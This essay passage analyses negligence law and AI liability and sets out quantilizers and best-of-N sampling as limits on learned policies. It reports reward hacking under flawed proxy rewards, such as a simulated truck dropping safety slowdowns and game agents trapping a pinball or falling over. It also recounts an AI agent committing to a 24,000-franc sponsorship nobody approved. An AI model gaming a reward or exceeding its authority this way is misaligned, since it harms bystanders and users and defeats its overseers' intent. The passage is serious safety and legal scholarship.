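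A minority practice in this sense is one that competent people defend. The frequency of an action in a record of demonstrations does not show whether anyone would defend it. Suppose 1 passage in 1,000 is fast. Every driver may lapse once in 1,000 passages and regret it, or one driver in 1,000 may always go fast and have good reasons. A base policy whose only inputs are the corner and the truck's speed will assign the same probability, 0.1%, in both cases. A defendant could argue that a minority of experts supported what the truck did only in the second case.

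*Helling v. Carey* (1974) went furthest in rejecting professional custom. Barbara Helling had seen the same eye doctors for nine years before they tested her for glaucoma, by which time she was 32 and had lost most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's Supreme Court nevertheless held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and held that following a profession's custom was negligent, which Hand had only said a court could do.

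The arithmetic favors testing less clearly than the court suggested. If the loss of sight is valued at $1,000,000, an illustrative figure, and testing would always prevent it, the test is worth $40 per patient. The test itself cost less, but some healthy patients have raised readings and need further examinations, and most patients would need testing more than once. Those costs are part of the burden too, and eye doctors were better placed than judges to estimate them. Washington's legislature passed a statute the next year to restore the professional standard, and few courts elsewhere followed *Helling*.

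### A new restatement for medicine

In 2024 the American Law Institute finalised a restatement on medical malpractice that moves doctors closer to the general rule. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that under section 5 of the restatement, custom informs the standard of care but does not determine it. The new definition requires the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, according to epocrates' *A new legal standard for medical negligence* (2025), which adds that juries may override customary practice.

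The definition still depends on doctors, but on what they regard as competent rather than simply on what they do. Unlike a pure custom rule, the new standard would not protect doctors who skipped a check that most doctors skip but think a competent doctor should make.

A restatement does not bind a state's courts until the state adopts it. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect states to adopt this restatement at different times and to varying degrees. They warn that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

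### How much should custom count?

The best argument for deferring to custom is that it can reflect knowledge that outsiders lack. Experienced drivers may slow at a corner because of near misses that nobody wrote down, and a new driver who copies them benefits without hearing about those incidents. This argument is stronger for a custom of taking a precaution than for a custom of omitting one. Slowing costs a trade money on every trip, so its members probably had a reason to start. A trade may omit a precaution because it is useless or merely because it is expensive, particularly when the people at risk are strangers.

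Custom also makes trials easier. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that courts should rely on custom less, but they grant that it simplifies fact-finding, protects defendants from jurors' whims and makes results more predictable.

They object that it penalises people who find something better. They imagine a doctor, Jane, who invents a way to stabilise the heads of car-crash victims with back injuries. Her method permanently damages the spine in 2% of patients, against 5% for the customary method, and costs the same. In 1,000 patients, it would cause 20 injuries instead of 50. But doctors who use the customary method may win every lawsuit over their 50 injuries, while Jane may have to pay for all 20 of hers, which gives her a financial reason to abandon the safer treatment.

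The example is most convincing for medicine under a strict custom rule. Parchomovsky and Stein describe ordinary negligence law as presuming that someone who omits a customary precaution was careless, which is harsher than section 13. Under section 13, Jane's figures would be strong evidence in her defense if the court let the jury hear them, but some state courts exclude expert evidence that falls outside the scientific consensus. The respectable-minority doctrine would not help her either, because an inventor is at first the only person who follows the new practice.

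Parchomovsky and Stein propose either removing custom's privileged status, so that courts compare costs and benefits directly, or giving proven innovations the same status as custom. They argue that the benefits of custom can never exceed the total value of all tort lawsuits, whereas the value of innovation is almost limitless. But they count only the innovations that work. A new treatment can be worse than the old one in ways that take years to appear, and a rule that penalizes departures from custom discourages those treatments too.

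A learned policy could be in Jane's position. A truck with a sensor that reliably detects what is round the corner could keep its speed and still hit fewer people than expert drivers do. A truck that keeps its speed without such a sensor departs just as far from expert practice, but the law can distinguish the two because the company can bring evidence of the risk. The company must have that evidence, though, and rising proxy reward does not provide it.

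### Jurors and doctors who take advice from AI

Legal scholars had predicted that the custom rule would deter doctors from following AI advice to give unusual treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors would react. They recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and kept 1,356, excluding others mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

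Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely mainly on court-appointed medical experts, not juries. The table gives the mean ratings; higher numbers mean participants judged the decision more reasonable.

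| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, Tobia and colleagues | US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. Participants therefore cared about standard practice, but they cared more about agreement with the AI. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, staying with standard care gave a doctor no protection, and doctors who did so scored slightly lower than those who followed the AI.

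The US replication found the same pattern with smaller effects, 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for giving the standard dose. Ratings for accepting and rejecting non-standard advice were statistically equivalent this time, as they were in both German samples. German adults gave standard care more weight than the AI's advice. German physicians tended to give the AI's advice more weight, and rated a doctor who followed it about the same whichever dose it recommended, although this sample was small and came from four academic hospitals.

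These results count against the prediction that jurors would punish doctors for departing from standard care on an AI's advice. They are weaker evidence about actual verdicts, because participants read a short description, heard no competing experts and did not deliberate. Hindsight may also explain part of the AI's influence since, as Tobia and colleagues point out, the advice was correct for the patient in every case where a doctor rejected it.

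A related experiment on radiology shows that an AI's findings can make people more likely to side against a doctor. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), half of the participants sided with the patient when a radiologist and an AI had both missed a brain bleed. Nearly three-quarters did so when the AI had found the bleed and only the radiologist had missed it. When both had missed it and participants learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, the share fell to a third.

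In all these experiments a human made the decision and the AI offered a second opinion, so the results do not show that jurors would forgive a learned policy that dropped a precaution without a human deciding. In the cancer scenarios the AI also had regulatory approval, and the hospital used it routinely. A truck's policy that departs from its demonstrators has no comparable support unless someone tests the departure separately.

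Courts will soon have real cases to consider. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. According to the review, using medical AI is not yet customary. It advises doctors who accept or reject an AI recommendation to record a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it.

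## Which harms must be foreseen, and by whom?

A learned policy can drop a precaution without anyone deciding that it should. If a truck driven by such a policy no longer slows at a blind corner and hits someone, its developers may truthfully say they never expected this. That answer matters because negligence law holds people responsible only for harms that a reasonable person in their position would have anticipated. Lawyers call this requirement foreseeability. When a court decides whether the defendant breached a duty of care, foreseeability determines the probability P in the Hand formula. Later in the case, it limits which of the resulting harms the defendant has to pay for.

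### The risk taken and the harm that followed

Courts judge breach by the risk the conduct created, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi. Two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent, because each exposed others to the same range of dangers.

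The calculation therefore has to include every foreseeable harm, not just the one that happened. Otherwise a defendant could make almost any precaution look too expensive by dividing the risk into small enough pieces. Suppose taking the corner fast carries a 1 in 50 million chance of a $1,000,000 injury and a 1 in 2 million chance of $60,000 of damage to stock. The expected losses are $0.02 and $0.03. Slowing costs $0.04, so neither risk would justify it alone, but together they come to $0.05 and the truck must slow.

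A careless person is not liable for every harm that results. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard knocked loose a package that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held for the majority that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing where she was. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought people owe care to everyone and that a jury should decide, as a matter of fairness, how far liability extends.

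*The Wagon Mound* (1961) limited liability for negligence in English law to the kinds of damage a defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Engineers on a ship of that name carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the engineers could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Australia, held that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire damage, although they could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf. In *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, the owners of ships damaged in the same fire brought different evidence. The Privy Council found that a competent engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and it held the operators liable.

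Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits a defendant's liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In a well-known illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a tram that was exceeding the local speed limit. The borough argued that the driver's speeding should defeat his claim. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court disagreed, because it was only by chance that the speed had put the tram under the tree as it fell. Similarly, a truck that skips its slowdown at a corner may reach the next aisle just as a lamp falls and bounces off its roof into a worker. The truck's speed contributed to the injury, but trucks should slow at corners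 for reasons unrelated to falling lamps.

### How exactly must anyone foresee the harm?

Any accident is unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail, so foreseeability is normally judged by the general kind of accident. Anyone could predict that trucks racing round a blind corner will eventually hit somebody, even though nobody could have predicted that a particular truck would hit a particular cleaner who had come back at 2 a.m. for his phone. A Connecticut decision that Abungu quotes requires the injury to be "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk".

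Rane describes an extreme example, *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949). A company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room where a gas heater was lit. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran out of one machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back into the machine, which exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but an explosion is the obvious danger of using gasoline near a flame, so the court held the company liable.

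Abungu notes that a claim may still fail if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. Yet in the case cited, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track into a second crash, and the court held that the passenger's injury was foreseeable. Developers therefore have a weak argument if they rely on the unusual way in which an ordinary type of accident happened.

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, explains why AI seldom changes the type of harm. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move so odd that one expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in Go. Phoning in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a different sense. The law professor Ryan Calo imagined a hybrid car that learns to run its engine in the garage overnight to start the day with a full battery, and poisons the household with carbon monoxide.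 Selbst considers this unrealistic for a system that can only drive. A policy that controls a truck may surprise its developers, but it will mostly cause the kinds of harm that trucks already cause.

General-purpose agents can stray further. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A developer who had thought only about badly worded emails would not have foreseen this type of harm.

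### The policy's own estimate

A trained policy may contain something like an estimate of risk. The truck's network, for example, may assign a value to taking the corner fast, based on the rewards that followed in training. The law does not use this estimate. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Rane also discusses, a man built a haystack beside his neighbour's property. When the neighbour warned him about fire, he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the neighbour's property was destroyed. The man argued that he was not intelligent enough to see the danger, but the court held him to what a reasonable person would have known.

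A reasonable person would also know that a training record without collisions is limited evidence of safety. After 100,000 fast passages without a collision, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 3 in 100,000. That limit is 750 times the rate at which the Hand formula starts to require slowing. The people who designed the training can calculate this. They may also know that cleaners use the corridor, a fact the policy may have no means of representing.

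The policy's estimate can still be evidence against its developers. If the network assigned an unusually low value to speed at one corner, and an ordinary check would have revealed this, a court could find that the developers should have known about the danger.

### A careless passage or a careless limit?

Developers choose a reward, a training method, a limit on how far the policy may depart from its demonstrators, and how much to test the result. They do not choose what the truck does on each passage. A passage can be careless when the choice of limit was not, and the reverse, because the two are judged by different tests. A passage is careless if a reasonable driver would have slowed, while the choice of limit is careless if it created an unreasonable risk, given what the developers could know before the truck moved.

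Suppose that relaxing the limit would save a fleet $40,000 a year in real costs. Based on earlier releases, the developer expects one relaxed policy in 20 to drop a precaution that mattered and cause $2 million of harm before anyone notices. The expected harm of $100,000 exceeds the saving, so relaxing the limit is careless under the Hand formula, even though the developer cannot tell which precaution will disappear. If only one release in 1,000 went wrong, the expected harm would be $2,000 and relaxing the limit would be reasonable, even though the release that went wrong might take corners in a way that no careful driver would.

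Testing can change the answer. If one release in 20 is bad, a $10,000 test that catches nine in ten bad releases cuts the expected harm to $10,000. The test and the remaining harm together cost $20,000. This is well below the $40,000 saving, even after a small deduction from the saving for releases that fail the test, so the developer may relax the limit if it runs the test.

Rane's proposal that models should meet the reasonable-person standard mainly concerns the system's behaviour. The standard gives developers a better target than imitation alone, because the reasonable person is not the average person. Average drivers sometimes text at the wheel, and a policy that copied their driving perfectly would also copy the effects of texting. But if a truck fails to meet the standard, a court still has to decide whether anyone was at fault. Rane argues that erratic behaviour by AI is itself a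 foreseeable risk, so people should deploy such systems only with reasonable precautions, if at all. This shifts attention from the truck's behaviour to the decisions people made beforehand.

Yao looks at those decisions directly. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, a court would examine how the developer designed the system, without having to judge whether its outputs were reasonable. It would look for four safeguards:

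- confirmation from a person before any high-risk action, such as an irreversible or legally binding one;
- a display of the system's uncertainty and sources wherever someone might rely on its advice;
- regular checks that the system is still pursuing the user's goals;
- tamper-evident records of what it did and who approved it.

Judges could verify these from code and logs, which is easier than assessing a network's statistical behaviour. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the safeguards work as intended, and that users may start approving everything out of habit.

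Confirmation suits agents that make a few large commitments, like the Davos sponsorship. A truck affects other people at every blind corner, and getting a person's approval there would usually take longer than the four seconds saved. For such a policy, it is better to ask when a new version starts driving differently from the last one, so that the warehouse can refuse the change. The four safeguards also don't address the most important choice here, which is how far training may move the policy from its demonstrators. A developer could install all four and still let it move much too far.

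### Users, operators and developers

The people nearest to an accident may have had the least chance of preventing it. Selbst considers professionals, such as doctors, who use AI for advice. Much of this software is valuable because it finds patterns that people cannot see, so a doctor often has no principled way to tell an error from a discovery. Selbst argues that a doctor who reasonably adopted the tool does not act unreasonably by missing an error that no human could detect. Holding the doctor liable anyway would be strict liability, or liability without fault. These tools might reduce injuries overall, but injured patients would often have no negligence claim against the doctor.

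This problem is serious for a policy that recommends insulin doses. A doctor who sees an unusually low dose may not know whether it is low because of something about the patient or because the policy has learned to save money. The problem is less serious for the truck. Selbst makes an exception for systems that replicate human abilities, because people can see when these go wrong. A warehouse manager who watches trucks race past a blind corner can foresee a collision without understanding neural networks.

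Some errors in medical software are visible too. Selbst describes a model of pneumonia risk that had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, probably because these patients sought help earlier and hospitals treated them urgently. A policy that treated them less urgently because of it would remove the care that had kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem because they had built the model to be interpretable, and because doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. If the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk, doctors would not have known whether to trust the link.

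In the second situation, a base policy can help by showing how often the demonstrators would have given the recommended treatment, even when nobody can explain the recommendation. A doctor who learns that experts almost never give so low a dose has a reason to check it, though the dose may still be right. This gives a user more chance to exercise care than Selbst allows for.

Abungu focuses mainly on developers and denies that unpredictability excuses them. Developers choose complex networks over more transparent models because the networks perform better. When they use reinforcement learning, they also give up the ability to specify what the system will do in every situation. Abungu argues that they should not benefit in court from opacity they chose.

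Abungu's proposed remedy concerns duty, the element that comes before breach. Most American states consider foreseeability when deciding duty as well as breach, although Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it for duty. In states such as New York, where courts examine the particular facts when deciding duty, a judge may dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital's AI agent puts a heart patient too low on the surgery list and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody would have anticipated this precise failure. Abungu wants courts to treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable when deciding duty. Juries would still decide breach and the extent of liability under the existing rules.

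The argument from choice is weak where no transparent model can do the job, because the only alternative may be to build nothing. It is stronger when applied to limits on deviation, because a developer who has trained a base policy can nearly always deploy it unchanged or with smaller changes. A court can weigh the improvement this gives up like any other burden. But Abungu's reform would only bring the case before a jury, without setting a standard for how much deviation is too much.

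Yao objects that proposals to define foreseeability broadly help to show that someone owed a duty, but not how to divide the fault among several companies. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, looks for an answer in agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Liability would depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

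Kolt also warns against applying all of agency law to AI. A principal's liability can depend on how much control it exercises, so a company could reduce its exposure by supervising its AI less. California's AB 316 partly prevents this. According to Yao, the statute bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. Agency law also holds agents with special skills to a higher standard, which might discourage the best-resourced companies from building specialised systems and leave that work to less careful companies.

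The agency rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. Abungu would relax the limit for duty but keep it for breach and for the extent of liability. Abungu's position fits dropped precautions better, because companies can foresee much of what matters about them if they share what they know. The truck's developer knows that the reward omits collisions and how far training has moved the policy. The warehouse operator knows which corners people use and which have a locked gate. Neither can estimate the danger alone, so a developer may be careless if it does not tell the operator what has changed, and an operator may be careless if it hears about the change and does not check the corners.

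### Foreseeing the gap without foreseeing the accident

A developer who trains a policy on an incomplete reward can predict from how training works that the policy will tend to drop precautions whose benefits the reward omits, even without knowing which ones. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) trace the risks of reinforcement learning to the way designers specify the task, and conclude that someone must review the design before deployment as well as the behaviour afterwards. They propose that developers publish "Reward Reports" recording what a system optimises and why its designers thought that appropriate. If such a report showed that the reward counted time but not collisions, the developer could hardly claim that no one could have foreseen the truck failing to slow down.

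An obvious objection is that such general foresight makes every failure foreseeable. Any developer knows that its reward is incomplete, so any harm would be an instance of a known type, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Selbst notices a similar paradox about future systems with general abilities, since knowing that a system could do anything might widen the range of harms that count as foreseeable. Abungu discusses a further objection from Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that such liability could still compensate victims and encourage general caution, such as the use of more transparent models. But compensating victims whether or not anyone was careless is the purpose of strict liability, so Abungu largely concedes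 the objection in that part of the answer.

A better answer is to require a description of the harm specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Something may go wrong" is too vague, but "the policy may stop doing things that the experts did to protect people" suggests comparing the new policy with the base policy, listing the situations in which they differ most, and asking someone who knows the warehouse to read the list. If this would have shown that the truck no longer slowed at the corner, the developer should have foreseen a collision there. If the change appeared only in circumstances that no reasonable amount of testing would have reached, the developer's general knowledge that rewards have gaps does not make the accident foreseeable. Under the Hand formula, the effort of making the comparison is a burden weighed against the expected harm, so a policy that could kill someone requires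 a longer search than one that could scratch a box.

This answer does not settle every case. Suppose that slowing at the corner also kept vibrations from loosening a gas fitting, which nobody knew. The truck stops slowing, the fitting loosens, and the leaking gas injures a worker. If the careless conduct was driving fast, the relevant risk was a collision, and section 29 excludes liability for the leak. If the careless conduct was letting the policy discard expert habits that nobody had examined, the leak seems to be the sort of harm that made the conduct careless. *The Wagon Mound* suggests that a court would still exclude liability, since the ship's operators were not liable for an unforeseeable fire merely because they could have foreseen fouling. Negligence law would then give developers little reason to preserve a habit for benefits that nobody has identified. A limit on how far the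 policy may deviate from the experts can still preserve the habit, because it restricts changes in driving whether or not anyone knows what the habit prevents.

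## How much deviation does a quantilizer allow?

Designers may want to improve on experts while preserving expert habits whose benefits nobody has identified. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to agents that simply maximise a score. A quantilizer may drop a precaution more often than the experts did, but only up to a fixed multiple of their rate. *New paper*, a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

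### The rule and its bound

A quantilizer uses a base policy and a fraction q between 0 and 1. In each situation, it ranks the possible actions by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones whose probabilities under the base policy add up to q. It then picks at random among those actions, in the same proportions as the base policy. With q = 1, it copies the base policy. As q approaches 0, it settles on the highest-scoring action that the base policy ever takes.

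The actions it keeps had a total probability of q under the base policy and have a total of 1 under the quantilizer, so each becomes 1/q times likelier. An action that straddles the stopping point keeps only part of its probability, and everything lower gets none. For every action a, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

where Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. The density ratio never exceeds 1/q.

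The base policy goes fast at the blind corner with probability 0.001 and slows with probability 0.999. Going fast ranks first because it saves four cents. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer samples from the top-ranked 0.1 of the probability, which consists of 0.001 for going fast and 0.099 for slowing. The truck therefore goes fast with probability 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, or once in 100 passages. No proxy reward could raise this rate, however much it favoured speed.

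The bound on harm follows directly. Let c(a) be the expected unpriced harm from action a, which is never negative, and let k be the average of c(a) over the base policy's actions. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ k / q.

Suppose a fast passage has a 1 in 10 million chance of a $1,000,000 collision, and slowing removes the risk. A truck that always went fast would then cause $0.10 of expected harm per passage, compared with $0.001 for the quantilizer and $0.0001 for the experts.

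This derivation does not depend on what the harm is, so the limit covers even harms that designers cannot name. But the derivation does not give the value of k, and the limit reduces savings. The quantilizer goes fast only once in 100 passages, even at a corner where a locked gate keeps everyone out. It earns $0.36 more per 1,000 passages than the experts, out of about $40 available.

The truck still slows down 99 times in 100 only because the experts almost always do. Where the experts' behaviour varies, a quantilizer moves to the less careful end of their range. Suppose they take another corner at 3 to 8 km/h, and exceed 7 km/h one time in ten. If the proxy reward favours speed, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 exceeds 7 km/h every time, and the k/q bound still holds.

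The limit is also relative to the base policy, which can differ from what the experts do. If behaviour cloning mistakenly assigned going fast a probability of 1 in 100, the quantilizer would go fast in 1 of every 10 passages.

### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Suppose designers will accept a policy only if its expected harm not counted by the proxy reward is at most 1/q times the base policy's, whatever that harm turns out to be. Taylor proved that the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward of any such policy.

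Suppose a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the demonstrators do, and that action is the only harmful one. Expected harm then rises by the same factor, the action's density ratio, so the policy exceeds the limit on expected harm. Any acceptable policy must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within that bound by raising the density ratios of the best-scoring actions to 1/q and dropping the other actions.

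An action that the demonstrators never take has no finite density ratio, so a policy that takes it has no guarantee. Carey points out that this affects methods that pick the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and closeness to the demonstrations. For example, a steering angle varies continuously, so the probability that a demonstrator chose any one exact angle is zero. A method that always picks one exact angle can therefore do unlimited harm in the worst case.

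The theorem compares policies against the worst harm imaginable, but designers can often rule some harms out. If they know that the gate is locked, they can lift the limit on deviation there. Quantilizing makes most sense for the harms they know nothing about.

### When imitation or optimisation is safer

A proxy reward can leave out benefits as well as harms. Carey asked what each method can guarantee when the omitted part of performance might be good or bad, assuming it averages at least −k over the demonstrators' actions. The guarantees depend on how good and how bad the omitted part can be.

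If it can be terrible but its benefit per action is at most some amount c, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee. Under the quantilizer, the omitted part averages at least

−k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

The extra term accounts for hidden benefits, which can mask hidden harms in the demonstrators' average. Suppose slow driving saved a tenth of a cent in tyre wear per passage. The experts' average could then be only $0.0001 below zero even if every fast passage did $1.10 of harm. With q = 0.1, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises from $0.001 to $0.01 per passage.

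On outcomes the reward omits, a quantilizer's average falls short of the best possible result by at most 1/q times as much as the demonstrators' average does. At a blind corner the best result is that nobody gets hurt, and experts achieve it almost every time, so their shortfall is tiny. It would be much larger for a doctor whose treatments often do great good or great harm that the reward does not count. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper similarly found that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

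The advice changes if uncounted harm is limited but uncounted benefit is not. If a fast passage did at most one cent of uncounted damage, a truck that always went fast would gain four cents and lose at most one. If the worst loss exceeds the possible gain, copying the demonstrators is safer. Carey proved that an intermediate policy can guarantee no more than a weighted average of what full optimisation and pure imitation guarantee, so one of the two always guarantees at least as much as the intermediate policy.

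When the omitted part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrators and another less often. The more frequent action might be disastrous and the less frequent one wonderful, and their effects might have cancelled out in the demonstrations. Even a small shift between them could then cause an arbitrarily large loss.

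Precautions mostly fit the case that favours quantilizing, because their benefit is the absence of injury, which has a natural upper limit. An agent with broad effects on the world fits less well, because its demonstrators may have done a lot of good that nobody measured.

### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games, each with a flawed proxy reward. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward. In Video Pinball, the player should score highly without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and collects points. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked whole recorded games by proxy reward and trained a network to copy the top fraction, q. Carey tested q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each value.

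| Game | Recorded runs | Proxy reward | What pure optimisation learned | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | To stay on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | To lean forward and fall over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | To trap the ball | Somewhat worse |

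The quantilizers had higher true performance than the pure optimisers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper. The theorems would suggest that quantilizing should have done best in Video Pinball, where it had a guarantee, since this was the only game in which the omitted part could only do harm.

Too little data may be part of the reason. The theorems assume that the base policy is known exactly, but Carey's quantilizer had only a sample of runs. At q = 0.01, the network had about 38 runs to copy in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The experiments are good evidence that quantilizing avoids the worst effects of a bad proxy reward, but weak evidence that it improves on copying.

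### Likely steps that add up to an unlikely plan

Over many corners, the k/q bound covers a truck's total harm only if that total is the sum of the harm at each corner. This is roughly true of collisions. But suppose a load falls off only when the truck takes two corners in a row fast. The experts do that once in a million pairs of corners. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that treats each corner separately does it once in 10,000 pairs, 100 times as often. Over n steps, the increase can reach a factor of (1/q)ⁿ.

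Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to limit. Suppose 100 fast passages in a year cause enough vibration to loosen a gas fitting. In 20,000 passages a year, the experts go fast about 20 times and essentially never loosen the fitting. The quantilizer goes fast about 200 times and loosens it around the middle of the year. It has stayed within its tenfold limit on fast passages, but the risk of loosening the fitting has gone from negligible to nearly certain. MIRI also mentions this problem, reporting Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

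One remedy is to quantilize whole plans. The truck could rank entire years of driving by proxy reward and draw one from the top tenth. It would then go fast about 28 times a year, and any harm, including a gas leak, would be at most ten times as likely as when the experts drive. But nobody could list every possible year of driving, and the truck would save only about 33 cents a year more than the experts do, compared with $7.20 for the quantilizer that treats each passage separately.

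Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that move between many states, some with a false reward signal. An agent that chooses at random among highly rewarded states may give up a lot of observed reward, but it often gets more true reward than an ordinary learner. How much it can guarantee depends heavily on assumptions such as how common highly rewarded states are.

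Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version of quantilizing for sequential decisions that limits how often the policy visits each state, where a state describes everything that affects what can happen next. For each state, compare the share of time that the new policy spends there with the base policy's share. Kosoy's method chooses the policy that maximises

average reward − η × (the largest of these ratios),

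where η is a positive number that sets how heavily unpriced harm counts. This gives the best guarantee against an adversary who may attach penalties to any states, provided that the average penalty under the base policy stays within a fixed limit. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, showed how to find the exact solution in polynomial time, so the work stays manageable as the number of states grows.

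This solves the gas-fitting problem if the description of each state includes how loose the fitting is. The experts almost never reach the state with a leak, so visiting it would create a very large ratio and the policy would avoid it. If the description includes only the truck's position and speed, the method can't distinguish a tight fitting from a loose one. Designers who don't know about the fitting are unlikely to include it. The limit on individual actions works even if designers don't know about the fitting, but it fails when harm accumulates.

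### Best-of-N sampling

*Quantilization*, an overview page on the LessWrong forum, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-N sampling is a related practical method that draws N actions from the base policy, scores them and takes the best. Engineers use it widely with language models because it needs no further training. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, treats best-of-N sampling as the natural way to build an approximate quantilizer.

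Best-of-N sampling has a similar ceiling. If the base policy takes an action with probability p, that action appears at least once in N draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most Np. Best-of-N can choose only actions it has drawn, so the density ratio is at most N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same expression to bound the KL divergence. With N = 10, the truck goes fast in 0.996% of passages, almost the same rate as with q = 0.1. By the same reasoning as before, expected unpriced harm is at most N × k.

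If the base policy has many possible actions, the best of ten draws averages about the 91st percentile of its actions by score, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages the 95th. The quantilizer gets more proxy reward under the same worst-case ceiling, as Taylor's theorem implies, but best-of-N stays closer to the base policy on average. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy by ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.40 nats for N = 10. The quantilizer's divergence is 2.30 nats when each action is rare.

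Jermyn doubts that quantilizers are worth much. Drawing more samples makes the agent both more capable and more dangerous, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of samples, N, while the optimisation gained grows only with log N. The method also needs a base policy that people trust. These are good reasons not to expect a quantilizer to be safer than the policy it samples from. But a designer who has already decided to improve on the demonstrators needs to compare quantilizers with other ways of optimising, most of which don't limit the density ratio.

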